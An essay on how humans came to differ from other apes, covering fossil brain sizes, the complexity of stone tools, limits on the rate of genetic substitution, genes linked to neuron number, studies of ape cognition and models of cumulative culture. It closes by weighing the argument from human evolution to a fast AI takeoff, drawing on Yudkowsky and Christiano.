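Researchers dispute what these two species could do. In 2023 Lee Berger and colleagues claimed that *Homo naledi* had buried its dead deep in a cave and engraved the walls. Other researchers replied that nobody had shown that the pits were dug on purpose, and that the engravings hadn't been dated. The excavators of *Homo floresiensis* originally linked it with hunting dwarf elephants and using fire, but later work attributed the traces of fire to modern humans who reached the cave afterwards. The evidence that *H. floresiensis* made stone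 tools is stronger. Its toolmaking isn't very surprising, because the first toolmakers had brains of about the same size.

If Berger is right, a brain of about 600 cc was enough to plan a burial, and skull volume is a poor guide to what hominins could do. But the evidence for the burials currently seems too doubtful to give them much weight.

### Counting the steps in a stone tool

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, according to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*. The next tradition, the Oldowan, began about 2.9 million years ago and involved striking sharp flakes from a stone held in the hand. Both kinds of toolmaking began well before the first clear increase in brain size.

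Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured how complicated toolmaking became by breaking 62 ways of making stone tools, from 57 sites, into distinct steps. Knocking a flake off a pebble takes few steps. The later Levallois method takes more, because the toolmaker first shapes the stone so that one well-aimed blow removes a flake of a planned form.

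Paige and Perreault estimated what an individual could invent alone by counting the steps needed to produce tools used by chimpanzees and other primates, flakes made by people with no training, and stones broken at random. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that these took one to six steps. Hominin tools took two to four steps until 1.8 million years ago, four to seven until 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 after that. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins had come to depend on cumulative culture by 600,000 years ago, because nobody could have invented the longer sequences in one lifetime.

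Simple tools never disappeared, and the main change was that the most complicated tools became much more complicated. This makes the result sensitive to the number of sites, because recent tools survive in greater numbers and come from more parts of the world, so archaeologists are more likely to find an unusually complicated one. The last range also covers 600,000 years, so it doesn't by itself show when the 18-step sequences appeared.

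The baseline may also be too low. A chimpanzee or an untrained student may be a poor stand-in for a *Homo erectus* who had handled stone since childhood. A higher baseline would put the start of cumulative culture later. But culture could also have started earlier than the tools suggest, because people can copy a four-step method from one another even if each could have invented it alone.

Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, examined the dates of African Oldowan sites and found no gap long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the skill of making stone tools and reinvented it. We'd expect a continuous record if each generation had learned from the last, but also if the tools were easy enough for hominins to keep reinventing, as *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* argues.

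### Was there a revolution in behaviour?

Some archaeologists place the decisive change much later. By about 40,000 years ago, people in Europe were making cave paintings, carved figures and flutes. Richard Klein argued that a genetic change about 50,000 years ago gave people fully modern minds, long after their skeletons and brain sizes had become modern.

In 2000 Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied that the revolution was an illusion, created by comparing modern humans in Europe with the Neanderthals they replaced. In Africa, the same kinds of behaviour appear at different times and places over more than 200,000 years. Later finds have mostly supported them. Shell beads from North Africa and the Middle East are more than 100,000 years old, and engraved ochre from Blombos Cave in South Africa is about 75,000 years old.

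The record from a cave in Kenya's coastal forest also looks piecemeal. *78,000-year-old record of Middle and Later Stone Age innovation* (Shipton, Roberts and colleagues, 2018) describes a change in stone tools about 67,000 years ago, after which new tools and ornaments appeared at different times.

A stronger objection to Klein comes from evidence about living people. Some populations in southern Africa began to separate from everyone else's ancestors well over 100,000 years ago, yet people everywhere have language, art and complex technology. A mutation 50,000 years ago would have had to spread through populations that were already far apart. That is possible, because there was some interbreeding, but it is simpler to suppose that their common ancestors already had the ability.

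Missing evidence could make the behaviour look more recent than it was. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* (Stibbard-Hawkes, 2025) uses the possessions of living hunter-gatherers to question what archaeologists infer from surviving objects. A group that makes its bows, bags and ornaments from wood, hide and plant fibre may leave little more than stone flakes. The oldest known bead shows that people could make beads by then, but they may have been able to do so much earlier.

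### Why farming came so late

Whenever modern behaviour began, it had little visible effect on the size of the human population for a long time. Estimates of the world's population just before farming range from about 1 to 10 million, and 4 million is a common middle estimate. Even if *Homo sapiens* had started with only 10,000 people 300,000 years ago, growth to 4 million would have averaged 0.002 per cent a year, or one doubling every 34,000 years.

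Farming began about 11,500 years ago in south-west Asia, 96 per cent of the way through our species' history so far. The delay has two main explanations.

Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the climate of the last ice age made farming impossible. The air was dry and held about a third less carbon dioxide than afterwards, which slowed plant growth. The climate also swung sharply within decades, so a community that depended on one crop would soon have met conditions that killed the crop. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* suggests that such swings also favoured learning from others, so the same climate may have favoured intelligence while preventing farming.

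The other explanation is that people weren't yet capable of farming. Where and when farming began is evidence against a biological version of this. Within about 5,000 years, people took up farming separately in south-west Asia, China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea. People had reached New Guinea roughly 50,000 years ago, so a mental ability that first evolved 12,000 years ago is very unlikely to have spread to all these places, whereas the climate improved in all of them. People at Ohalo, by the Sea of Galilee, also seem to have sown wild cereals 23,000 years ago, in the middle of the ice age.

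But climate can't be the whole explanation. The world was also warm between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, and the climate seems to have been fairly stable for much of that time. *Homo sapiens* lived in Africa and the Middle East, with brains as large as ours, and left no trace of farming. Perhaps people then lacked some mental ability that evolved later, before humans spread around the world. But they may just as easily have lacked accumulated knowledge about plants, or lived too sparsely to need crops.

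The late start of farming is poor evidence that earlier humans had low intelligence, because farming wasn't an obvious improvement. Early farmers were often shorter and less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them. Farming's main advantage was that it fed more people per square kilometre, which matters little to a small group with plenty of land.

### Three records on one timeline

The table combines the three records. The population and energy figures are rough estimates. The energy figures include food, fuel and the work of animals and machines.

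| Period | Brain volume | Steps to make a stone tool | People alive | Energy per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 375–775 cc | 2–4 | unknown | little more than food |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 900–1,150 cc in most *Homo erectus* | 4–7 | unknown | little more than food |
| 600,000 to 12,000 years ago | about 1,350 cc in *Homo sapiens* by 300,000 years ago | 5–18 | 4 million by the end | 5,000 kcal |
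| AD 1800 | about 1,350 cc | – | 1 billion | 15,000 kcal |
| Today | about 1,350 cc | – | 8 billion | 50,000 kcal |

Brain volume took about 2 million years to double. The longest toolmaking sequences grew from seven steps to 18 in at most 600,000 years, a doubling every 440,000 years or less. The human population doubled about every 1,800 years between the start of farming and AD 1, when there were roughly 200 million people. It then doubled about every 800 years until 1800 and every 75 years since. Total energy use has grown about 20,000-fold since just before farming, and nearly 30-fold in the last two centuries.

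Human population and energy use therefore grew suddenly by any biological standard, starting nearly 300,000 years after brains reached their present size. Brains grew gradually, at least as far as the fossils can show, and toolmaking advanced at a pace somewhere between the two.

Historians can date the recent changes in this timeline to within decades, but the older population figures are averages over much longer periods, so they must be smoother than the real history. A hunter-gatherer population could have grown at 1 per cent a year for three centuries, become 20 times as large, and collapsed in the next drought, and estimates spaced 10,000 years apart would show almost no change. Slow average growth before farming shows only that people couldn't sustain fast growth, not that they were incapable of it.

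## What separated humans from other apes

Human population and energy use began to grow rapidly nearly 300,000 years after brains reached their present size, so a larger brain can't be the whole difference between people and chimpanzees. It may have made the other differences possible, though. Researchers offer three main explanations, which lead to different predictions.

One view is that the human brain is an ape brain with more neurons. If so, people should outdo apes at every kind of thinking by roughly similar margins, and the genetic changes behind the difference should mostly affect how many neurons an embryo makes.

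Humans may have evolved new wiring for particular abilities, such as grammar. If so, people should be far ahead of apes in those abilities and about level with them in others, and many of the important genetic changes should affect how neurons connect.

People may owe most of their advantage over other apes to cumulative culture, the knowledge that earlier generations improved and passed on. If so, a person facing a new problem alone should do little better than an ape, people should outperform apes most at copying others, and people cut off from their neighbours should lose skills.

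### How many genes selection had time to replace

Extra neurons and new circuits both require genetic changes, so it helps to know how many changes selection could have made. If our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees 6.5 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, 260,000 generations have passed since then.

In 1957 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane estimated how fast selection can replace one version of a gene with a better one throughout a population, a process called substitution. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, reconstruct his reasoning. For the better version to take over, carriers of the old one must die earlier or have fewer children. Haldane added up these "selective deaths", counting missing births as deaths. The total depends on how rare the better version is at the start, but hardly at all on how much better it is, because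 a small advantage causes fewer deaths per generation over more generations.

If the better version starts as 1 copy in 10,000, the total is typically about 18 times the size of the population (2 × ln 10,000 ≈ 18.4). Haldane used 30 to be cautious. He also guessed that a species could sustain selective deaths of about 10 per cent of its population per generation, which gives:

30 ÷ 0.1 = 300 generations per substitution

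At that rate, selection could have completed about 870 substitutions since the split. Those would have had to account for changes in the brain as well as the rest of the body, including the feet, pelvis, skin and gut.

Haldane's figure is probably too low. He compared the average individual with an ideal one that had the better version of every gene, but when hundreds of genes are changing at once, no real individual has them all. Warren Ewens instead used the best individual likely to exist in a population of a million. With the same 10 per cent allowance, and genes that each give a 1 per cent advantage, he calculated that a substitution could happen about every 20 generations.

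Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein asked how many offspring a population can spare, which let them avoid using the ideal individual. If each adult has k offspring that survive all other causes of death, the shortest possible interval between substitutions is ln(1/p) ÷ ln(k), where p is the starting frequency of the better version of the gene. With k at 1.1 and p at 1 in 10,000, the interval is 97 generations for organisms with one copy of each gene, and roughly twice that for organisms with two copies, such as humans.

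| Calculation | Generations per substitution | Substitutions since the split |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 300 | 870 |
| Nei and Felsenstein, two gene copies | 193 | 1,350 |
| Nei and Felsenstein, one gene copy | 97 | 2,700 |
| Ewens | about 20 | 13,000 |

All four rows rely on Haldane's guess of 10 per cent. Matheson and colleagues checked it against data on 517 genetic lines of thale cress, a small weed, grown under eight combinations of place, water and crowding. Between 8.5 and 95 per cent of deaths were selective. Thale cress is a poor guide to apes, which have far fewer young, but the results show that Haldane's figure doesn't hold everywhere. If a third of our ancestors' children had died for reasons that selection could act on, k would have been 1.5, allowing about 5,700 substitutions.

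Other critics have raised different objections to the calculation. The mathematician William Feller, whose argument appears in *Feller's Contributions to Mathematical Biology* (2015), pointed out that Haldane's total makes sense only if the population stays the same size. If the population shrinks, the total can exceed the number of individuals who ever carried the old version of the gene. In simulations described in *Resampling the pool of genotypic possibilities*, favoured genes in sexual populations spread as fast when selection acted on many genes as on few.

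Substitutions close together on a chromosome can also interfere with one another. According to *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, this interference starts to matter at around one substitution every two generations per Morgan, a unit of distance along chromosomes. The human genome is about 35 Morgans long, so the limit would be millions of substitutions since the split.

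A few thousand useful substitutions seems a reasonable guess, and 870 a cautious one. Even 13,000 would be a tiny share of the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees, whose genomes differ at about 35 million single letters of DNA. Roughly half of those changes happened in the human lineage.

### Mutation load and drift

Most of those millions of letters changed through genetic drift, the random rise and fall of gene frequencies from one generation to the next. Drift needs no selective deaths, but it doesn't favour useful mutations and often eliminates them. A new mutation that gives a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, because the first few carriers may, by chance, fail to pass it on. In a breeding population of 10,000, an advantage much smaller than 0.005 per cent makes almost no difference to a mutation's chance of spreading.

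Harmful changes can spread by drift as well. *The inevitability of unconditionally deleterious substitutions during adaptation* (2013) models a population already about as well adapted as drift allows. In one version of the model, the next substitution has a 1 ÷ (2 + n/2) chance of being beneficial, where n is the number of independent traits under selection. With ten traits, the chance is one in seven. Some useful substitutions in human evolution must therefore have made up for earlier harmful ones.

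Selection also has to keep removing new harmful mutations. Haldane showed that the resulting loss of offspring, called the mutation load, depends on how often such mutations arise and not on how harmful each one is. *Phenotypic Mutation Rates and the Abundance of Abnormal Proteins in Yeast* explains this principle for large asexual populations. A lethal mutation kills one carrier at once, while a mutation that lowers survival by 1 per cent lasts about a hundred generations and causes roughly one death in that time. If one child in ten had a new harmful mutation, removing these mutations would use up Haldane's whole allowance of selective deaths. Fewer deaths are needed in a sexual species, where one death can remove several harmful mutations together, but even then not all selective deaths could go towards improving the brain.

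### Why the genome needs rules for wiring a brain

Even a few thousand changes would be far too few if each one added a single connection between neurons. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) calculates how many bits it would take to list the brain's connections. With 10¹¹ neurons, naming the target of one connection takes 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is slightly more than 10¹¹. At a thousand connections per neuron, the list comes to 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has 3 × 10⁹ letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. That is about 600,000 times too small, which Zador rounds to six orders of magnitude.

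The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome could in principle list them all. A mammal's genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so it has to give rules for growing one instead. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. For example, the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours is enough to specify a grid of any size. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* later modelled this constraint. In the model, compressing a network's design into a small genome favours simple circuits that the brain can reuse in many places.

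Specifying extra neurons takes very little information under such a system. If each cell that gives rise to the cortex divides once more before its descendants become neurons, the number of neurons doubles. Getting from a chimpanzee's 6 or 7 billion cortical neurons to our 16 billion takes between one and two extra rounds of division. This supports the view that humans have more of the same brain. Zador also sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's lacks.

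But a short rule can also create new circuitry, for instance by sending one kind of axon to a new destination in every brain that inherits the rule. The bottleneck leaves room for a few new pathways like this, but makes it unlikely that humans evolved long lists of new connections or a large store of inborn facts. It doesn't restrict culture, because parents and teachers pass on knowledge without putting it into DNA.

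### Genes for making more neurons

Geneticists have found several genes that exist only in humans and seem to increase the number of neurons. The best-studied is *ARHGAP11B*, which began about 5 million years ago as an incomplete copy of an older gene. A later change to a single DNA letter enabled it to multiply basal progenitors, dividing cells that produce many of the cortex's neurons.

*Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reviews experiments in which researchers added the gene to other mammals. Mouse embryos made more basal progenitors, and the normally smooth cortex folded in half of them. Ferrets produced neurons for longer. Marmoset fetuses given the gene along with the human DNA that switches it on grew a larger and more folded cortex.

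Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues (2022), in *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, tested the gene's effect in chimpanzee organoids, clumps of brain tissue a few millimetres across grown from stem cells. They inserted the gene after about eight weeks of growth. Two days later, the share of basal progenitors among the treated cells and their descendants had risen by about 10 percentage points, to twice the level in untreated organoids. When the researchers blocked the gene's effect in human organoids, the share of dividing basal progenitors fell to the chimpanzee level.

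That is good evidence that the gene affects these cells, but most of the data come from one chimpanzee cell line and one human one. An organoid has no blood supply, no senses and no behaviour, and it can't show how large the finished brain would be. The evidence that the gene affects intelligence comes from mice, which learned better after researchers added the gene to their genome.

The *NOTCH2NL* genes keep the cortex's stem cells copying themselves for longer before they turn into neurons, so more neurons form. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (Real, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the working human copies began to diverge from one another about 3 million years ago, and that the two most similar separated about 1.7 million years ago. Our ancestors' brains began to grow clearly larger around that time.

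The dates are less certain than they look because one copy of the gene sometimes overwrites another. This resets the genetic clock, so an estimate may date the last overwriting rather than the original duplication. Overwriting is also common today. All of 69 human chromosome sets had the copy called *NOTCH2NLA*, but in 23 of them it had also replaced the copy called *NOTCH2NLB*. People evidently don't need both, although they may need the same total amount of the two.

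Patients provide some evidence that the amount of the protein matters. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that 72 per cent of people with a deletion in 1q21, the stretch of chromosome that contains the working copies of the gene, have unusually small heads, and 42 per cent of those with a duplication there have unusually large ones. But the same stretch also contains other genes active in the developing brain, which could also affect head size. Selection also seems to have reduced the protein's level, according to *Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels*, which would be odd if more of it were always better.

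People also differ in how many copies they have of *TBC1D3*, a third gene family linked to cortex growth. *Independent expansion, selection, and hypervariability of the TBC1D3 gene family in humans* found differences of up to 20 copies, so the number of copies can't have a large, simple effect on intelligence. This may be because only some of the copies are active.

The genes found so far fit the prediction that important changes affect neuron numbers, but researchers went looking for such genes. At least one human-specific gene, *SRGAP2C*, instead affects the connections between neurons, slowing their maturation and increasing their density. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* finds hundreds of duplications particular to each ape lineage, including chimpanzees and gorillas. Most have no known function, and researchers have searched far less for effects on the chimpanzee brain than on the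 human brain.

The number of genes involved weakens the idea of a single lucky mutation. Counting substitutions can also mislead, because one substitution can add a lot of DNA. The duplication behind *NOTCH2NL* copied about 70,000 letters at once, and selection could spread the whole piece as a single substitution.

### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as cups changed places, comparing quantities and choosing a tool. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying how they opened a tube.

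Children and chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent of the physical trials right, and orangutans about 60 per cent. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74 per cent and both ape species about 35 per cent. The biggest difference was in copying a demonstration, which most of the children but hardly any of the apes managed. As *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes, Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence against a general rise in intelligence. They argued that humans have a special set of social skills that lets children learn from their culture, and that the wider advantages come later.

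A two-year-old child's brain is already more than twice as heavy as a chimpanzee's, yet the children and chimpanzees tied in the physical tasks. This is some evidence against the view that more neurons improve every kind of thinking. But the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and had much more experience of reaching for food than the children, which could have hidden a difference in ability.

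The test also seems poor at detecting differences in physical reasoning. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, whose scores were broadly similar to the apes', even though a baboon's brain weighs a third as much as a chimpanzee's. If the tasks don't distinguish baboons from chimpanzees, equal scores for chimpanzees and children are weak evidence that their physical reasoning is equally good.

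Frans de Waal and colleagues objected to the social tests. A human ran every test, so only the children were watching their own species. The children also had a parent beside them, while a barrier separated the apes from the experimenter. Apes might do much better at copying another ape. Even if they did, the result would still show that human children are very good at learning from people by the age of two, which is what the cultural explanation depends on.

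### What chimpanzees can learn from one another

Chimpanzee communities have their own traditions. According to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for more than 4,000 years. Some researchers doubt they copy the technique. They think seeing others with nuts and stones only draws a young chimpanzee's attention to these objects, and it then works out the method by itself. If they're right, chimpanzee culture can't go beyond what one animal could invent.

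van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this on 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a Zambian sanctuary. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. The box stood in each enclosure for three months, with about 75 balls nearby. Both groups once broke the lid off and helped themselves, but no chimpanzee ever worked the drawer.

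The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch her for 39 two-hour sessions. Fourteen more chimpanzees learned to use the box, and each had watched another chimpanzee use it from close by at least nine times. The order in which they learned matched who had watched whom.

This is strong evidence that chimpanzees can learn from others a skill they are unlikely to invent. But most of the video from the first three months was lost in a theft, and a chimpanzee might have invented the skill given more time. The chimpanzees also learned slowly and unreliably. One called Renate saw the skill performed 406 times and never managed it. Learning a finished skill is also different from improving it over generations.

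Evidence that chimpanzees improve on existing tools comes from *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), in which Gunasekaram and colleagues compared tool use and genes across wild populations. Female chimpanzees usually leave the group they were born in and can take skills with them. According to a University of Zurich release, where one site had a complex set of tools and another had its simpler parts, genetic markers showed that females had once moved between the two sites. The complex sets may have developed from the simpler tools as ideas spread. The researchers found only a few such cases, and nobody saw the improvements happen.

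Chimpanzees therefore seem to have the beginnings of cumulative culture, and perhaps other animals do too. Bighorn sheep that people moved to new ranges didn't migrate at first, but over decades and generations their herds travelled further and got better at finding fresh grass. The difference between humans and other animals seems to be one of degree, but small differences in how well animals copy can have very large effects because copying errors build up.

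### When skills accumulate and when they decay

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared cumulative culture to a ratchet, a wheel that turns forward and can't slip back. In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model of when the ratchet holds. In each generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person alive. Copying is hard, so most end up less skilled than that person. A few do better, through luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation copies the best of them.

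Let a be the amount by which a typical learner falls short of the model, and b the spread of results among learners. The average skill then changes in each generation by:

change = −a + b × (ln N + 0.577)

The first term is the copying loss. The second is the gain from having N chances of an exceptional result. It grows with the logarithm of N, so each doubling of the population adds the same amount.

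A hard skill, such as building a seaworthy boat, might have a = 9 and b = 1. Among 8,000 learners, average skill then rises by 0.56 per generation (−9 + 8.99 + 0.58, with rounding). Among 4,000, it falls by 0.13, and among 500, by 2.2. The break-even population is about 4,550, but for an easier skill with a = 5, it is only 83. A small, isolated population can therefore keep its simple tools and slowly lose its complicated ones, even if its members are as clever as everyone else.

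Better copying has the same kind of effect as more people. If improved teaching cut the loss for the boat from 9 to 7, the break-even population would fall from about 4,550 to 616. In the model, a modest improvement in how well apes copy could turn skills that always decay into skills that keep improving, without any sharp change in the brain.

### The Tasmanian example

Henrich built the model to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania. People had walked there from mainland Australia when the sea was lower, and rising water cut them off more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived on the island, with a much simpler set of tools than mainlanders had. The island's older sites contain bone tools and fish bones, but both disappear between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago. In Henrich's account, the population was too small to keep up its hardest skills once it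 lost contact with the mainland.

Some of these changes may have been sensible choices. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the islanders' tools suited their needs, and that differences in climate and ways of finding food explain why some hunter-gatherers have more complicated tools than others. Seals and shellfish may have provided more food for the effort than fish did. Comparing the island with the mainland also exaggerates the losses. Mainlanders adopted some tools, such as shell fish-hooks, long after the rising sea had cut Tasmania off, so the Tasmanians' ancestors never had them.

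In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues criticised the model itself, including its assumption that everyone copies the best person in the population. Tasmanians lived in small bands and would never have met most other Tasmanians, but mainlanders would never have met most of their own population either. If N is the number of people a learner can observe, it may have been a few hundred in both places, and total population size would matter only through chains of contact between bands.

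Comparisons between societies give mixed results. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that among ten Pacific island societies, larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complicated ones. Mark Collard and colleagues found that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted the variety and complexity of tools better than population size did. In a laboratory experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, groups of 8 or 16 people were better at keeping a complicated virtual fishing net in use than groups of 2 or 4. Larger groups therefore seem better at preserving complicated technology, but Tasmania is a doubtful example of this effect.

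### How culture and brain size drive each other

In Shulman's account of the human niche, culture made larger brains more useful and helped to feed them. Larger brains would also have let groups retain harder skills, which in turn would have made even larger brains useful.

How far this loop goes depends on how much further growth each increase in brain size supports. Suppose a 10 per cent increase allows enough new culture to support another 5 per cent, which supports another 2.5 per cent, and so on. Total growth then levels off at about 20 per cent. If each increase instead supports another at least as large, growth continues until something else stops it, such as the width of the birth canal. Two species could start out almost the same and end up very different because only one of them just reached that threshold.

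A comparison of two orangutan species gives some support to the idea that social learning favours intelligence. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tested both species in zoos, where they live in similar conditions. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than Bornean ones and were more cautious and restrained. But Bornean orangutans evolved with poorer food and have smaller skulls, so diet could explain the difference just as well.

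We understand the causes of the human case less well than this loop suggests. A trait that sets living people apart may be a result of culture rather than its original cause. For example, the genes that let many adults digest milk spread after people had begun to keep dairy animals. Children's eagerness to copy could also have evolved after culture began. If cumulative culture began by 600,000 years ago, as the stone tools suggest, genes have had about 24,000 generations to adapt to it, easily enough for genetic change to obscure what the first cultural humans were like.

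It is also unclear what was missing before then. Perhaps our ancestors' ability to copy improved slowly until skills stopped decaying. Or they may have copied well enough for a very long time but had little worth copying until someone invented something especially productive, such as a flexible system of symbols. The surviving tools are consistent with both histories, though the second would have depended much more on luck.

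### Can the explanations be separated?

Culture alone clearly doesn't explain the difference between humans and other apes, because chimpanzees given access to human culture could absorb only a little of it. In the twentieth century several couples raised chimpanzees at home like children. One chimpanzee, Viki, learned to say about four words after years of training. Another, Washoe, was taught sign language instead and learned more than a hundred signs, but never used them with anything like a child's grammar.

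A human brain without the right culture doesn't do well either. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The explorers ate the same fern as the Yandruwandha, but apparently didn't prepare it in the way that makes it safe. A third member of the party, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha looked after him.

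Both failures show why it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the human advantage comes from the brain and what percentage from culture, because each is worth much less without the other. The evidence does allow a rough account of what each contributed. Growth in the number of neurons is well established, is easy to produce with few genetic changes, and probably made people better learners. Culture explains why human abilities kept increasing for so long after brains had stopped growing.

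New circuitry is the hardest of the three to assess. In 2008 James Rilling and colleagues compared brain scans of humans, chimpanzees and macaques, and found that a bundle of fibres linking areas important for language reaches much further in humans. Chimpanzees have a smaller version of it, so evolution may have extended an old pathway rather than built a new one. Deaf children in Nicaragua had no shared sign language until schools brought them together around 1980. They created one within a few years, and younger pupils made its grammar richer. They can't have learned the grammar from adults, so something in their brains must have prepared them for it. Nobody has yet found a way to tell whether that was a special circuit for language or a very good general ability to learn, combined with a strong urge to communicate.

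## The argument from human evolution to a fast AI takeoff

Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives whose effects on the world could hardly be more different. People who expect a fast AI takeoff often treat this contrast as their best historical evidence. Their argument has four premises:

1. Humans differ from chimpanzees by a small change in the brain, which evolved in a short time.
2. That change brought an enormous gain in power.
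3. The gain reflects the returns to intelligence itself. Around the human level, a slightly better mind can do vastly more.
4. AI will pass through a similar region as developers improve it.

If all four premises are true, developers could go from an AI about as useful as a chimpanzee to one far more capable than us by making it a few times larger or adding one good idea. They would get little warning, because the last system before the jump would look unimpressive. The first three premises are claims about our past, while the fourth depends on how people build AI.

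### Yudkowsky and the growing brain

Yudkowsky gave a brief early version of this argument in a 2008 passage that *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes. He wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, and compared it to a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the question as one about returns on investment. He proposed that each side draw a curve showing how much ability it thinks a given investment produces, and state which historical facts would refute that curve.

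Yudkowsky doesn't think such a curve can be read directly from human ancestry. Our ancestors' brains tripled in size and their ability rose greatly, but he rejects the conclusion that tripling a brain must therefore be worth a great deal. He takes the growth as evidence that each extra gram was bringing a larger benefit than before, presumably because the wiring had improved.

The argument is that selection enlarges a brain only until the burden of an extra gram equals its benefit. Suppose a brain of mass m has a benefit of a × ln(m) and a burden of c × m. The best size is then a ÷ c, and once a lineage's brains reach it, they stop growing unless a or c changes. Better wiring could triple the best size by tripling a, but so could a 50 per cent rise in a together with a halving of c. Meat and help with the young would have reduced the burden, and culture could have made the same wiring more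 useful by providing more that was worth learning. So the balance of benefit and burden must have shifted, but Yudkowsky is guessing when he credits the wiring.

He also wants to use this history to set a lower limit on the returns. If each step towards human intelligence had required ten times as much searching as the one before, brain growth should have become extremely slow. Instead, it seems to have accelerated in the later lineages. That counts against steeply diminishing returns, at least up to the human level.

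Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the comparison to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and argue from this that AI might cross a similar threshold without anyone knowing beforehand where it is.

### How small the change was, and how large the gain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's about 28 billion, a difference of 1.6 doublings. Getting from a roundworm's 302 neurons to a human's takes about 28 doublings. If our common ancestor with chimpanzees had a brain about the size of theirs, the human lineage made roughly 6 per cent of those doublings in the last 1 per cent of the time since neurons first evolved. The change was small but several times faster than average, so the first premise holds. It wasn't sudden, though, since it took about 260,000 generations,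 and ordinary selection could have enlarged the brain faster.

The second premise is obviously true of people today, but much less obviously true of people 12,000 years ago, who had the same brains and numbered about 4 million. For comparison, there may have been about a million chimpanzees as recently as 1900. Humans had already spread to every continent except Antarctica 12,000 years ago, which no other ape came close to doing, but a biologist looking only at population would have seen a successful species, not a new force on the planet. AI Impacts similarly argues that selection favours the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term, and that by this measure it is unclear whether humans were disproportionately better than earlier hominins.

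Yudkowsky answers that 10,000 years is very short in evolutionary time, and that brains selected for chipping hand-axes and outwitting other people were good enough to build nuclear plants without a new design. He is right that no further biological change was needed, or at least nobody has found one. But then the second premise has to be that the change in the brain made an enormous gain possible, and that a very long accumulation of knowledge produced it.

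### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that AI progress will probably be continuous because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something first. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, since they are biologically close to humans but have had almost none of our impact on the world. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for that impact.

Chimpanzees live by finding fruit, avoiding enemies and managing their relations with other chimpanzees. Selection favored those skills and gave little weight to making tools, doing science or accumulating culture. The two sets of skills overlap, which is why humans could evolve at all, but they differ enough that simple changes might make a chimpanzee much better at tools, science and culture. When a lineage's circumstances change, selection can abruptly start to favor skills like these. Those skills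 then improve fast, even if each step is small.

Dairy cattle show the same pattern. Wild cattle produced enough milk for a calf, and natural selection did not favour producing more. The average American dairy cow gave about 2,400 kg of milk in 1950 and 10,800 kg in 2020. That increase is instantaneous on an evolutionary timescale, but it averages about 2 per cent a year. It began when breeders started selecting hard for milk, and nobody would infer from it that cows had crossed a threshold in milk production.

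Christiano adds that selection acts mainly on individuals, as well as being unable to favor traits for their future benefits. Individuals gain little from sharing what they know, though their group may gain a lot, so selection could have done little to improve culture for a long time. He suggests comparing humans and chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees evolved for. He thinks humans would still do better, but the gap would look far less stark, more like the one between chimpanzees and gibbons or between gibbons and lemurs.

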